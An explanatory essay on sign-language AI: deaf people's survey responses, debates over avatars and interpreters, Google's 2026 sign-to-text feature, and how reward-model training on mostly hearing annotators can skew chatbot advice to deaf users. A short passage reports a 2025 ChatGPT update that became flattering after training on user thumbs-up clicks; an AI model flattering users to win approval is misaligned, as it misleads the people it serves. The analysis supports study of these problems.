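Under the first theme, webinar participants wanted each person to be able to accept or refuse automatic interpreting, but also wanted representative bodies such as the National Association of the Deaf to have some control. These wishes could conflict if a patient wanted to use an AI interpreter that the association had advised the hospital not to buy. Shaul says such organisations should "influence and advise" decision makers, which leaves open whose choice should prevail when an individual and an organisation disagree.

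Grieser cited video remote interpreting as a reason to involve deaf people early. American hospitals began using this service, in which a human interpreter appears on a screen, some 20 to 25 years ago. She said it was introduced without input from deaf people and had been extremely harmful in hospitals. One respondent to Atwell and colleagues described a friend with cancer who was expected to watch the screen while in extreme pain. Another liked video interpreting because it avoided the wait for an interpreter to arrive. A hospital that let patients choose between video and in-person interpreting could serve both of these people.

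As Shaul pointed out, people spend little time discussing what they all agree on, so an analysis of the webinar discussions can miss it. A survey that lists concerns would catch such a point, but only if somebody had thought to include it.

The interpreters' registry and an association of interpreter trainers led the group, and both have an interest in strict rules for automatic interpreting. Shaul's company collects signing data for AI, so he would benefit if developers paid for better data. These interests don't make the conclusions wrong, but neither the group nor its audience was a neutral sample. Shaul told the Colorado board that he represented "only a small part" of the deaf community. CoSET has since helped produce a toolkit for organisations considering AI interpreting, according to MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting*.

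### How the questions shaped the answers

The survey by Atwell and colleagues gave people a list of five concerns based on the earlier American study. The first was "Hearing people making money from sign language technologies". A list reminds people of concerns they might not have raised themselves, and people often favor options near the top, so the list and its order may have inflated the 81%.

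The open answers suggest a different order of importance. When respondents wrote about experiences that had influenced their opinions, 12 expressed doubts about accuracy and only three mentioned research dominated by hearing people. But this question had its own bias, because people are more likely to remember a bad caption or a frozen video call than who owns the company behind it. Neither result gives a reliable ranking, though both show that accuracy and control matter to some people.

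The later survey's list of five concerns also left out data privacy and employment, although respondents could write in their own concerns. In the American survey, 91% of participants had at least one concern about data privacy and 81% had at least one about employment. The later results therefore don't show that deaf people had stopped worrying about interpreters' jobs or about what happens to videos of their signing.

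Two other choices probably made support look stronger. The researchers defined "sign language technology" to include dictionaries, video editing tools and teaching software, so someone who wanted a better dictionary but opposed automatic interpreting could reasonably answer yes. In the question about useful experiences, the researchers gave "a lack of an interpreter" as an example of when technology might help. Some of the nine people who mentioned problems with interpreters may have done so because of it.

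The researchers probably also undercounted conditional support by offering "yes", "no" and "other" as answers. A person who supported development only under deaf leadership had to choose "other" and write an explanation. Ticking "yes" was quicker, especially for someone who finds writing difficult.

### Asking signers in writing

The questionnaire came in ten written versions, including English, Spanish, Farsi and Japanese, but in no sign language. The researchers offered to try to arrange interpreting for anyone who asked. Glasser, Minakov and Bragg (2022) note in *ASL Wiki* that deaf signers typically prefer ASL and are often less fluent in written English. Atwell and colleagues simplified their consent form after feedback that it was hard for people less comfortable with written languages. Others may have given up at the consent form without reporting the problem.

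The missing people probably include signers who find writing difficult, who have the most to gain from software that turns signing into speech. Between 30% and 50% of each group of respondents saw needing to read, write or type less as a benefit, and the share would probably be higher among signers who struggle with writing. The written format may therefore have understated demand for translation. It may also have understated concern about accuracy, because people who learned to sign late may sign in ways that software recognises badly.

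Signed questions would not have removed every difficulty. Tran and colleagues provided ASL videos, but their participants still typed any comments. If a survey also accepted signed answers, people could explain a condition in their own language, though someone would then have to translate the answers or analyse them in sign.

Atwell and colleagues used Google Translate to read the answers that were not in English. This did not affect the tick-box percentages, but it could have affected the themes, because a mistranslation might turn "only if" into a plain yes or make a sarcastic comment look sincere. There is no obvious reason why such errors would favor one side, but only two or three people raised some of the themes, so a single misread answer could change the count considerably.

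Online recruitment could have distorted the results in either direction. The researchers contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries and posted in 39 Facebook groups. They promised to donate $5 to the World Federation of the Deaf for each of the first 1,000 completed surveys, but received 42 surveys. People who are tired of hearing about researchers' projects may have ignored the invitation, which would make support look too high. People without good internet access would also be missing, and if they have fewer interpreters and are more open to an alternative, the survey would understate support.

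All four researchers are hearing, and they acknowledge that this has shaped how they analyse and interpret the findings. They have worked with deaf colleagues and consulted papers by deaf researchers, but they chose the questions and sorted the answers themselves. Deaf respondents might soften their criticism for a hearing team, although the survey was anonymous. Hearing researchers anxious not to repeat old mistakes might also find criticism because they expect it.

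The paper's discussion of identity may be an example. It reports that support for development was more conditional among people who saw deafness as a cultural identity than among those who saw it as a disability. Support was 77% in the first group and 100% in the second, but that 100% was at most two people. Among those who saw deafness as both, support was 62%. These numbers don't show that a stronger cultural identity makes people more sceptical. Deaf researchers reading the same table might have questioned that conclusion sooner, or might have shared it.

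### Some deaf people want fewer interpreters in their lives

Organisations usually present a common position. The European Union of the Deaf's *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers to a "collective commitment" to sign languages and deaf rights. A united position helps in negotiations with a government, but it can hide how differently people feel about depending on interpreters.

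One respondent to Atwell and colleagues complained that interpreters "exploit our need for them" by charging high fees, and were often unavailable when the respondent's hearing children were young. Another had benefited greatly from automatic captions and expected machine signing to become just as common, even if imperfect. The same person told the story of the friend with cancer, so they welcomed captions but did not trust every use of technology in hospitals.

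Human interpreting can also be hard to understand. *Cripping AI* cites a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, in which fewer than 10% could fully understand the interpreting on television. Hearing interpreters there usually follow Chinese grammar when they sign. Television viewers cannot ask the interpreter for a clearer version, so the figure does not apply to every interpreted appointment. But it shows why a deaf person might want something other than more of the same interpreting.

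By contrast, Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues argue that AI is never an adequate replacement for a qualified interpreter in a medical consultation, a legal interview or an immigration hearing. They also warn of "access hierarchies", in which some deaf people get human interpreters and others get cheaper software. Their position conflicts with the wishes of the American survey participants who chose 5 for medical settings, at least if they were imagining software in place of an interpreter.

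The conflict is partly about whether one person's choice affects other people. Banning the software would take away a useful option from a patient who prefers it for a private conversation. But critics of avatars fear that if it is allowed, the hospital might cut back on interpreters for everyone else. There is some basis for this fear, since deaf patients have objected to hospitals offering video remote interpreting in place of in-person interpreters.

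### Good enough for whom?

Maartje De Meulder, one of the five deaf and hard-of-hearing researchers who reviewed the field's datasets, rejects the choice between avatars and the current interpreting system. In *Is “good enough” good enough?* she notes that people use automatic translation and captions every day knowing they are imperfect. Deaf people are in a different position because laws and institutions have made them rely on interpreters for much of public life. A tourist can put the phone away after a poor menu translation, but a deaf patient may have to use whatever the hospital provides. In that case the hospital has decided for the patient that it is good enough.

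She is nearly as critical of interpreting. She calls it a "Band-Aid solution" that cannot expand to meet everyone's needs and mostly benefits deaf people who already have good access to it. She thinks developers aim too low when they take interpreters as their standard, since a machine that matched a mediocre interpreter would still leave a deaf person struggling to follow.

De Meulder also doubts developers' assurances that avatars are only for when no interpreter is available. She calls this argument a "red herring" because she expects institutions to use avatars in place of live interpreters. Experience with video interpreting supports her expectation, though it also shows that some patients prefer video to an in-person interpreter.

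Asking users whether a system is good enough may not show whether it is. Deaf people have a lifetime of practice making sense of signing of widely varying quality, and may treat an avatar as one more style to put up with. They may also say they understood it because they feel they should appreciate something made for them. Both would make ratings too high. Expectations could push ratings either way, since people who expect very little are easily impressed and people who expect a fluent signer are disappointed. Ratings from participants who watch an avatar at home, where they can look away, may also not reflect how well it would serve a frightened patient who has to keep watching.

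She made these points about tests of avatars, but most also apply to surveys. Tran and colleagues asked about software that did not yet work well enough for real use, so participants had to imagine how well it would work. A person who says they would use it at a business may change their mind after one failed conversation at a bank.

De Meulder accepts avatars for routine information, as WFD and WASLI do, but also for simple exchanges such as ordering coffee, and possibly where a deaf person wants privacy from an interpreter. She does not propose banning the technology from whole areas of life. In medicine, for example, she wants developers and deaf organisations to distinguish uses that might help from uses that should remain off limits. She also urges deaf organisations to think further ahead, because their 2018 warnings described the technology of the time. In a later paper, *Deaf in AI*,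 she argues that the long preference for interpreting as the main form of access has shaped how AI is developed.

She doesn't say what a better system would look like, but her advice about medicine suggests that the next survey could ask about different medical uses separately. Tran and colleagues treated medical settings as a single item, so a person who would gladly use software to book an appointment, but never to hear a diagnosis, had to give one rating from 1 to 5 for both.

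## Google's sign-to-text feature of 2026

On August 12, 2026, Google announced sign-to-text, a feature that would let owners of its new Pixel 11 phone sign instead of typing. It translates American Sign Language into written English using a model named SL2T ("sign-language-to-text"). It handles whole sentences, which the gloves never did. Signers can use it for their own messages and searches, and deaf people worked on it from the start. If deaf people like it, any of these differences could be the reason. Older technologies that deaf people adopted are better evidence of which one matters.

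### From fingerspelling to whole sentences

Google's researchers began with a much smaller problem, recognising fingerspelling. Starner, Sepah and colleagues (2023) wrote in *American Sign Language fingerspelling recognition* that most deaf and hard-of-hearing people can't start a search by voice. A phone that recognised fingerspelling would let them spell the search out by hand.

For *FSboard* (2024), the researchers recorded 266 hours of signers fingerspelling phrases with one hand in front of a phone's selfie camera. In a test on 15 signers, a simple program made about one error for every nine characters. The researchers still considered translation of full ASL sentences far from usable. In the dataset's documentation, Starner and Tanzer (2025) are much more careful than the press office that promoted Ryan Patterson's "translating glove" in 2001. They ask others not to exaggerate the dataset's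 scope, because fingerspelling is only one part of ASL.

Whole sentences required more data. In *YouTube-SL-25*, Tanzer and Zhang (2024) called data the bottleneck even for ASL, one of the better-studied sign languages. They gathered over 3,000 hours of captioned YouTube videos in more than 25 sign languages. In 2025 Google demonstrated a model called SignGemma and invited deaf people and developers to try it. A Google product manager called it "the most capable sign language understanding model ever", according to Slator's *Google Invites Feedback for SignGemma, a New AI Sign Language Translation Model*. A year later Google made almost the same claim about SL2T, with a benchmark score and a product that people could buy.

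### How the phone turns signing into text

Suppose a deaf person wants to search the web for a pharmacy that is open on Sunday. Yuan (2026), in *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*, and Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026) describe what happens:

1. The user opens sign-to-text in Gboard, Google's on-screen keyboard, and signs to the front camera with one or both hands.
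2. A program on the phone finds points on the user's face, hands and upper body and records how they move. These points are called landmarks.
3. The phone sends the landmarks' coordinates to Google's servers and can discard the video immediately.
4. SL2T translates the coordinates directly into English, and the text appears while the user is still signing.
5. The user reads the text, corrects any mistakes by typing, and starts the search.

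Because the feature sends coordinates instead of video, Google does not receive a picture of the user's face or living room. This addresses part of the privacy worry that most participants expressed in the survey by Tran and colleagues. But the coordinates must contain everything the user signed for the server to translate it, so users still have to trust Google with their messages.

SL2T also does not use glosses. They are slow and expensive to produce, as Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues point out, and this limits how much video a model can learn from. Because SL2T doesn't need them, Google could train it on over 100,000 hours of data in more than 50 sign languages, about 30 times as much as YouTube-SL-25. About a quarter of the data is in ASL. Google DeepMind reports that training on many languages together worked better than training on one, because the model learns structures that sign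 languages share.

Google has not explained where most of the 25,000 hours of ASL in its dataset came from. It said in its announcement that it collected data with deaf partners, but not how much they supplied. Miako Villanueva of Gallaudet University wants anyone building AI for ASL to consider whether the data reflects natural, everyday signing and the diversity of deaf communities. Even a dataset this large could come mostly from interpreters or from people who never agreed to train a translation program.

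Google's engineers also worked on problems that matter more on a phone than in a laboratory. A person holding a phone has only one hand free to sign, and about 10% of signers are left-handed. The model also had to learn not to produce text when nobody is signing.

### What a score of 70 means

Google DeepMind tested SL2T on FLEURS-ASL, a set of English sentences that five certified deaf interpreters had translated into ASL. SL2T translated the signing back into English and scored 70 on the BLEURT measure, higher than any previously reported result. It had not been trained on the benchmark's examples.

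BLEURT is a language model that compares a translation with the original English sentence and predicts how highly a person would rate the match. Its developers trained it on people's ratings of translations between written languages, so it resembles a reward model. It can produce a score without anyone having watched the signing. It should give a high score to a correct paraphrase such as "Northern areas can expect rain tomorrow", which BLEU scores lower because of its wording. A score of 70 does not mean that 70% of the sentences were correct.

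The human baseline published with the benchmark was 64.6, possibly on a different selection of sentences. SL2T's higher score doesn't mean it translates better than a person, because a person may convey the right meaning in words that BLEURT rates lower, while a program trained on a lot of English text tends to choose likely wording. The test was also easier in some ways than everyday use. The interpreters spent five or six hours preparing for each hour of material, whereas people in everyday conversation sign without preparing.

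Google published some of SL2T's mistakes alongside its successes. One test sentence describes a feathered bird of prey that supposedly walked upright and had claws like a Velociraptor. SL2T's translation described a creature that "eats grey" and walks on two legs like a velociraptor. SL2T misread the fingerspelled word "prey" and omitted the claws, which the interpreter showed with a classifier construction.

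The second error is more worrying. A hearing person who reads "eats grey" will suspect a mistake, but has no reason to suspect that the claws are missing, because the sentence reads well without them. *SLU-2K* (2026), which proposes testing sign-language translations with questions about their content, warns that fluent output can leave out crucial facts. It criticizes BLEU and a similar measure, ROUGE, but BLEURT also reduces a whole sentence to one number. A translation that leaves out "not" or "only if I have a fever" could still score well.

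The signer can check the text before sending it, which the wearer of a talking glove could not do. But signers who find written English difficult are less likely to notice errors in it.

Google also acknowledges that SL2T can struggle with regional signs, grammatical details and facial expressions, according to Now Toronto's *'This is what AI should be used for'*. It may therefore still turn a question marked only by raised eyebrows into a statement, or misread the signer from Maine whose "Portland" looks like "purple".

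### Who shaped it, and who could have stopped it

Sam Sepah, a deaf Google employee, conceived the project. RIT's *NTID Foundation Board* describes him as a co-founder of sign-language research at the company. Google DeepMind says that deaf partners helped collect data, deaf users took part in studies, and deaf experts assessed the likely impact. By contrast, SignAloud's inventors heard from their own university's ASL teachers only after winning a prize.

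Google also set up an AI Sign Language Advisory Committee, which it says brings together many deaf organisations and subject experts from around the world. Its members include the Deaf Professional Arts Network and the National Technical Institute for the Deaf (NTID), a college of the Rochester Institute of Technology. The committee and Google wrote an impact report on what the software can do and where it fails. Google plans to do the same for all its major sign-language releases.

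According to Google DeepMind, the committee lets deaf communities "directly influence our development priorities". The company does not mention any power to delay or stop a release. The committee therefore has about as much authority as the deaf representatives in the procedure that Hickman and colleagues proposed for British public bodies, who can object but not veto. Members do have some informal leverage, because if they refused to sign an impact report, Google would have to release the product without one or explain the refusal.

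Some members might find it awkward to use that leverage. Sepah sits on NTID's foundation board, and Google's charitable arm funds NTID to build AI tools, including a grammar tutor that runs on Google's models, according to Google's *Natively Adaptive Interfaces*. The Deaf Professional Arts Network published the FSboard dataset jointly with Google. The field is so small that organisations that know enough to advise Google have often already worked with it. Members with no other business with Google would find it easier to object, though these ties don't show that anyone softened the report.

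Shortly before the release, deaf leaders were asking for more than influence. Joseph Murray, president of the World Federation of the Deaf, told Gallaudet University that deaf decision-makers from 50 countries had expressed clear expectations about consent and decision-making power in workshops, and had distinguished genuine partnership from tokenism. Murray wanted formal positions that would give deaf communities "real leverage". A committee that co-writes the impact report has much more than a token role, but it still depends on the company to act on its advice.

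### "Strictly for low-stakes communication"

The impact report limits the current version to low-stakes uses such as messages, web searches, notes and casual conversations. Google says the tool should not replace qualified interpreters in high-stakes settings. The restriction appears in the headline of Glenn's *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’* (2026).

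The wording clearly excludes a diagnosis, a police interview or a court hearing. It is less clear about everyday uses that can have serious consequences. Gboard works wherever a person can type, so a user can sign a note to a friend, a message to a doctor or an application for housing benefit. Web searches are on the approved list, but a parent might search for the right dose of a child's medicine. Hickman and colleagues made a similar point about a person with a severe allergy ordering food in a café.

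The limit also works only if people outside Google respect it. Sign-to-text is part of Live Transcribe, a Google app that captions what people nearby are saying. A deaf customer can read a shop assistant's question and sign the answer, which the assistant then reads on the phone. Sign-language gloves translated only the signing, not the hearing person's reply. A hospital receptionist could see how well the app works at the front desk and conclude that the patient won't need an interpreter for the appointment.

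Some journalists have already described the feature more generously than the impact report does. On December 1, Google extended it to selected Samsung, Motorola and other Pixel phones. In *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola phones*, Schenck (2026) told hearing readers that their phone was now ready to be their "on-demand ASL interpreter". He was describing a convenience for people who might one day meet a signer, but a manager with an interpreting budget could easily make the same mistake of treating the feature as an interpreter.

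### Reactions since August

Google DeepMind says its testers found signing "faster, more natural, and more delightful" than typing in English. That is plausible for people whose first language is ASL. But the company does not say how many testers it had, how it chose them or whether any disliked the feature, so the statement is closer to an endorsement than to a research finding.

The early public praise came from people whose connection to deaf communities is unknown. The news outlet Now Toronto described the online response as largely positive, based on anonymous Reddit comments. One commenter thought the feature seemed good for "deaf and or mute people" but did not know whether anything like it already existed, which suggests the commenter was not part of a deaf community. ThePrint quoted an X user who called it the good kind of AI. News stories about sign-language gloves drew similar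 enthusiasm from hearing people.

A demonstration from September is more informative. *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo* (Keverenge, 2026) described a Reddit video in which the text kept up with a person signing to the phone. The video suggests that the feature works outside Google's presentation, though people rarely post clips of ordinary failures. Neither the comments nor the video shows whether deaf signers have kept using sign-to-text after trying it.

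There was clear interest in signing to AI before the feature launched. Khadijat Rashid, Gallaudet's provost, looked forward to deaf people interacting with AI "using direct ASL rather than typing queries in English". Voice assistants had left many signers out. *Empirical Investigations and Dataset Collection for American Sign Language-aware Personal Assistants*, a dissertation written during the coronavirus pandemic, reported that about 128 million people in the United States used one. Pixel owners can now sign to Google's assistant, Gemini, and read its reply. Christian Vogler had suggested a similar use of sign recognition as a better one than translating devices.

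### Technologies that deaf people took up

Deaf people have often adopted new communication technology quickly. In 1964 Robert Weitbrecht, a deaf physicist, built a device that let teletypewriters exchange messages over ordinary telephone lines. He and two deaf partners then worked to get surplus machines into deaf people's homes. Text telephones were slow. Both callers needed a machine, only one could type at a time, and they had to use a written language such as English. Many deaf people used them anyway, because until then they had needed a hearing person to make phone calls for them.

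Video relay later let signers make phone calls in their own language. The signer makes a video call to an interpreter, who speaks to the hearing person by telephone and signs the reply. In the United States, a federally managed fund pays for the interpreting, so the caller does not have to ask a hospital or employer for it.

Captions help with the other side of a conversation, which is understanding what the hearing person says. Google developed Live Transcribe with Gallaudet and released it in 2019. Raja Kushalnagar, who directs a technology degree at Gallaudet, uses it every day to read what shop assistants say, and types his replies. Gallaudet University's *google live transcribe reaches over one billion downloads* reports that he considers its success proof of a huge demand for products made with deaf users in mind. There are far fewer than a billion signers, so the download figure shows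 that captions are popular but doesn't show how many signers use them.

Deaf people also took up text messaging, which telephone engineers had not designed for them and over which they had no control.

### Quality or control?

One explanation of the earlier rejections is that the products were bad. If so, deaf people should accept a good translator whoever makes it. The other explanation is that deaf people had too little control, in which case they should object even to an excellent product if hearing people designed it and decided how to use it. SL2T can't settle the matter, because it differs from a glove like SignAloud in too many ways:

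| | SignAloud (2016) | SL2T (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality** | Recognised hand movements and missed the face | Translates whole sentences, with some errors |
| **Purpose** | Speaking to people who don't sign | Dictation, searches and casual conversation |
| **Participation** | Hearing students consulted ASL teachers after the prize | A deaf employee conceived it, and deaf people tested and advised on it |

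Both explanations could account for either a warm or a cold reception. If the reception is cold, critics could blame the remaining errors or the committee's lack of a veto.

The older technologies somewhat weaken each explanation. Text telephones were clumsy but popular, so a product does not have to work especially well to succeed if it gives deaf people something they badly want. Text messaging weakens the control explanation, since deaf people used it despite having no part in designing it. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because text messages did not involve sign languages, and nobody could accuse the engineers of profiting from ASL or misrepresenting it. A company that sells sign-language translation uses something that deaf communities regard as their own, and they may reasonably expect more say over it.

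A closer comparison is between video relay and video remote interpreting, the hospital service that Star Grieser criticised, because both put a human interpreter on a screen. Signers use video relay for calls they have decided to make, whereas a hospital can impose remote interpreting on a patient who wants an interpreter in the room. Since the technology is nearly the same, the difference in reception suggests that choice matters a great deal. But poor quality also matters more in a hospital, since a frozen picture does more harm during a diagnosis than during a call to a plumber.

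This comparison also shows that "control" can mean either a person's choice about when to use a technology or a community's say over how companies build and sell it. Participants in the webinars run by the group that became the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (2024) wanted both. Text messaging offered only the first, which may be why it caused so little trouble. Sign-to-text offers a lot of personal choice, since users can go back to typing at any moment, but less collective control. That may satisfy people who mainly want a convenient keyboard, but it would not satisfy those who object to hearing people profiting from ASL, a concern that most deaf respondents shared in the survey by Atwell and colleagues.

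A product can also be poor because deaf people lacked control over it. Deaf signers could have told the glove makers at the start that ASL uses the face, and the engineers might then have chosen a camera or a different project. Deaf people's work on SL2T may account for some of its accuracy, though Google's enormous dataset probably accounts for more. When participation improves a product, it makes less sense to ask whether quality or control won people over.

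Changing one thing at a time would give better evidence. Google plans to add more sign languages, and SL2T will probably translate some of them less accurately because it has less data for them. If the committee and the intended uses stayed the same and the phones were equally easy to get, weaker demand in those languages would suggest that quality affects demand. If a competitor released an equally accurate translator without consulting deaf people, its reception would help test whether participation matters. Researchers could also describe the same imaginary product to different groups of signers, changing only its error rate or who had the power to stop its release.

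A hospital could use sign-to-text for a different purpose, to replace interpreters. The software and the deaf people who worked on it would be the same, but patients would no longer choose whether to use it. If patients who happily sign their text messages objected, neither poor translation of everyday messages nor a lack of deaf involvement in development could explain their objection.

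## How an annotator pool turns outsiders' assumptions into model behaviour

A deaf patient deciding between an app and an interpreter may ask a chatbot for advice, and so may the hospital manager who pays for interpreters. The chatbot's advice depends partly on which answers people preferred during its training. Few of those people are likely to be deaf signers, and the usual way of turning their choices into scores lets an assumption common among hearing people outweigh what signers know.

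### The people who trained InstructGPT

OpenAI described one annotator pool in detail when it introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, wrote sample answers and ranked those the model produced (Ouyang, Wu et al., *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers checked how often the applicants' flags and rankings matched their own, and graded the written replies from 1 to 7. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and a grade of 6.

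The researchers wanted people who would notice harm to many groups. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographic criteria, so they asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they were comfortable judging. A hearing applicant could feel comfortable judging text about deaf people while knowing very little about them.

Nineteen labellers answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not disability, so they don't show whether any labeller was deaf.

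Labellers had to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. In the final evaluations they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and in borderline cases ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. If the question is about a hospital visit, a hearing labeller who follows this advice imagines a visit where everyone speaks a language she can hear.

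The same instructions also told labellers to consider the people the task would affect most. Asking who those people are is better for a deaf patient, but the labeller still has to guess the answer. The researchers had earlier asked labellers whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation, since labellers could not see how an output would be used.

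Ouyang and colleagues said openly whose preferences they had trained the model on. The labellers made the choices, but the researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and the customer waiting list had started with OpenAI's employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

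Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons. If that person misjudged a question about deaf patients, there was no second judgement to contradict theirs.

### Who gives feedback now

AI companies still pay people to compare answers. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says workers on data platforms help through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Such workers judge under time pressure and may reward an answer for sounding confident even when it is wrong, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They could therefore prefer "Download this app" to advice about whom to call and how far ahead, because it sounds more confident.

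But paid workers are now one source among several. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) also lists chats from users who press a feedback button or agree to share their data, employees' use of unreleased models, and AI-generated material. The summary does not break down the preference data by who supplied it. That breakdown would be useful because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the choice of labellers determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

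Feedback from users, who seem the closest to the people affected, can make a model more flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then withdrew it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept the model from flattering people.

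Users also click to rate advice before they can know whether it worked. A deaf patient may like a suggested app, then discover at the appointment that it can't follow her signing. If a receptionist asks how to prepare for a deaf patient, the receptionist rates the answer and the patient has no say.

Experts know more about a subject, but not necessarily about the lives of the people it affects. Many doctors, for example, have advised against signing to deaf children. A surgeon can spot a mistake in an answer about anaesthesia and still assume that lip-reading is enough for a consultation.

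*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that preference data is now often based on comparisons made by AI judges. Anthropic has its model Claude use a written constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. If a principle favored answers that make disabled people more independent, an AI judge trained on admiring news stories about talking gloves might well pick the app.

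The principles can also reflect their writers' assumptions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" among its authors. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen outside reviewers were Catholic clergy. A bishop can improve a passage on moral reasoning but may not know what happens to a deaf patient when a hospital forgets to book an interpreter.

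A company can ask the public instead. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about the Model Spec, its written rules. Respondents largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some where people disagreed. But going by the World Federation of the Deaf's estimate of 70 million signers, a random sample of 1,000 people would include only eight or nine signers, so broad agreement in such a survey is almost no evidence of what signers think.

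### How choices become a score

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns contests between pairs into scores. Let R(A) and R(B) be the rewards for two answers. The probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = R(A) − R(B)

If the rewards are equal, d is 0 and the probability is 50%. The probability rises to about 73% when d is 1 and about 95% when d is 3.

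Training infers the rewards from people's choices. Each choice adds a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the reward model assigned to the answer the person picked. When many people compare the same two answers, A and B, the total penalty is lowest if the predicted probability of picking A equals P, the share of people who picked it. A's reward minus B's reward is then ln(P / (1 − P)), the log of the odds.

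In an invented example, a deaf signer asks how to prepare for a hospital visit. Answer A recommends a translation app, and answer B explains how to request an interpreter. Outsiders (raters who don't sign) choose A 70% of the time, while deaf signers choose it 10% of the time. If deaf signers make up 2% of the annotator pool and outsiders the rest, A gets 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 68.8% of the choices.

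| Who makes the choices | A's share | A's reward lead |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders alone | 70% | 0.85 |
| Pool with 2% signers | 68.8% | 0.79 |
| Pool with one-third signers | 50% | 0 |
| Signers alone | 10% | −2.20 |

Adding signers as 2% of the pool lowers the lead over B only from 0.85 to 0.79. B would come out ahead only if signers made up more than a third of the pool. Even 2% overstates their share of the world's population, which is less than 1%.

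Hiring more people from the same sources only makes the developers more certain of a result that most signers would reject. Increasing the number of choices from 100 to 10,000 cuts the margin of error on the 68.8% from about nine percentage points either way to less than one, so the larger dataset may look like better evidence.

The last step of training can magnify the lead, depending on β, the weight of the penalty that keeps the main model close to its starting point. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, then in theory the best trade-off is to give them at odds of e^(d/β) to 1. With β at 1, the model would recommend the app 68.8% of the time, like the raters. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, which would make the model recommend it practically every time. Real training does not reach this limit, but it can still make a minority's preferred answer much rarer than it was among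 the raters.

The assumption may also spread to other questions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that when many preferred answers share a feature, such as a polite tone, a reward model may score answers higher for that feature even where it is irrelevant. If raters often preferred answers that recommended an app, the model might also give a high score to an answer that recommends one to a deaf person asking about an upcoming court hearing, though no rater had seen that question.

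The example depends on the two groups disagreeing. Real signers might be more divided than the invented 10% suggests, as they were when Tran and colleagues asked about using software in medical settings. If 60% of signers preferred A, the pool would match the majority view by luck. But the developers would not know this, because the pooled figure would be about 70% whether 10% or 60% of signers preferred A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the point that pooling many raters' choices does not reveal a neutral "human preference". The score depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers.

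### Learning signers' preferences separately

A reward model receives the question as well as the answer, so it can learn to score answers differently when someone mentions signing. But it learns this from the people who judged answers to such questions, and in the example 98% of them were outsiders. To capture signers' preferences separately, developers could train a reward model only on signers' choices, or train a shared one that also receives the rater's group as an input.

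In a pool of 10,000 choices, signers make 200, picking the interpreter 180 times and the app 20 times. Outsiders make the other 9,800 and pick the app 6,860 times. For the interpreter to tie with the app, developers would need 4,900 choices from signers instead of 200, or would have to count each signer's choice 24.5 times. Ouyang and colleagues suggested something like the second option, in which labellers from a minority group might get more weight on text that disproportionately affects that group.

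If the developers analyse the signers' choices separately from everyone else's, 200 signers are plenty for a reliable estimate. It would put signers' support for the app at 10%, give or take about four points, regardless of the number of outsiders. Proportional sampling fails because it keeps a small group small and then combines its choices with everyone else's in a single score.

However, developers must know which choices came from signers. If 68.8% of choices favour answer A, the pool could contain two groups that disagree sharply, or everyone in it could pick A 68.8% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two answers cannot reveal the separate preferences in a mixed pool. Without information about the raters, developers need rankings of at least three answers to identify those preferences.

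Developers could record which annotators sign, if they are willing to say, or train a separate reward model for each annotator, as described in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025). Separate models avoid the need to ask anyone about their hearing, but each has far fewer choices to learn from than a model trained on the whole pool.

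The chatbot must also detect when to apply the signers' preference. This is easy when a user mentions that she signs, but guessing from someone's written English would be unreliable and intrusive. The signers' score is also an average, so following it overrides the preference of the one signer in ten who prefers the app. A good answer could explain how to request an interpreter and mention the app, but raters can't choose that answer if nobody shows it to them.

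### What a choice between two answers cannot record

Comparisons became popular because they are easy to make and fit the formula. But a rater who has to pick A or B cannot express several objections that matter a great deal in disputes about sign-language technology.

**Both answers are bad.** Suppose one answer recommends an app and the other recommends bringing a hearing relative to interpret. A signer who dislikes both may pick the relative as the lesser evil, and training then makes that advice more likely. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, which can be the same for two terrible answers as for two excellent ones.

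InstructGPT's labellers could report that both answers were bad, because they rated each one from 1 to 7 and could tick a box for harmful advice before ranking them. But the reward model learned only from the rankings. The researchers encouraged labellers to tie answers of similar quality, then dropped the ties from the reward model's training. A signer who gave both answers a 1 and ranked them equal would have had no influence on the reward model.

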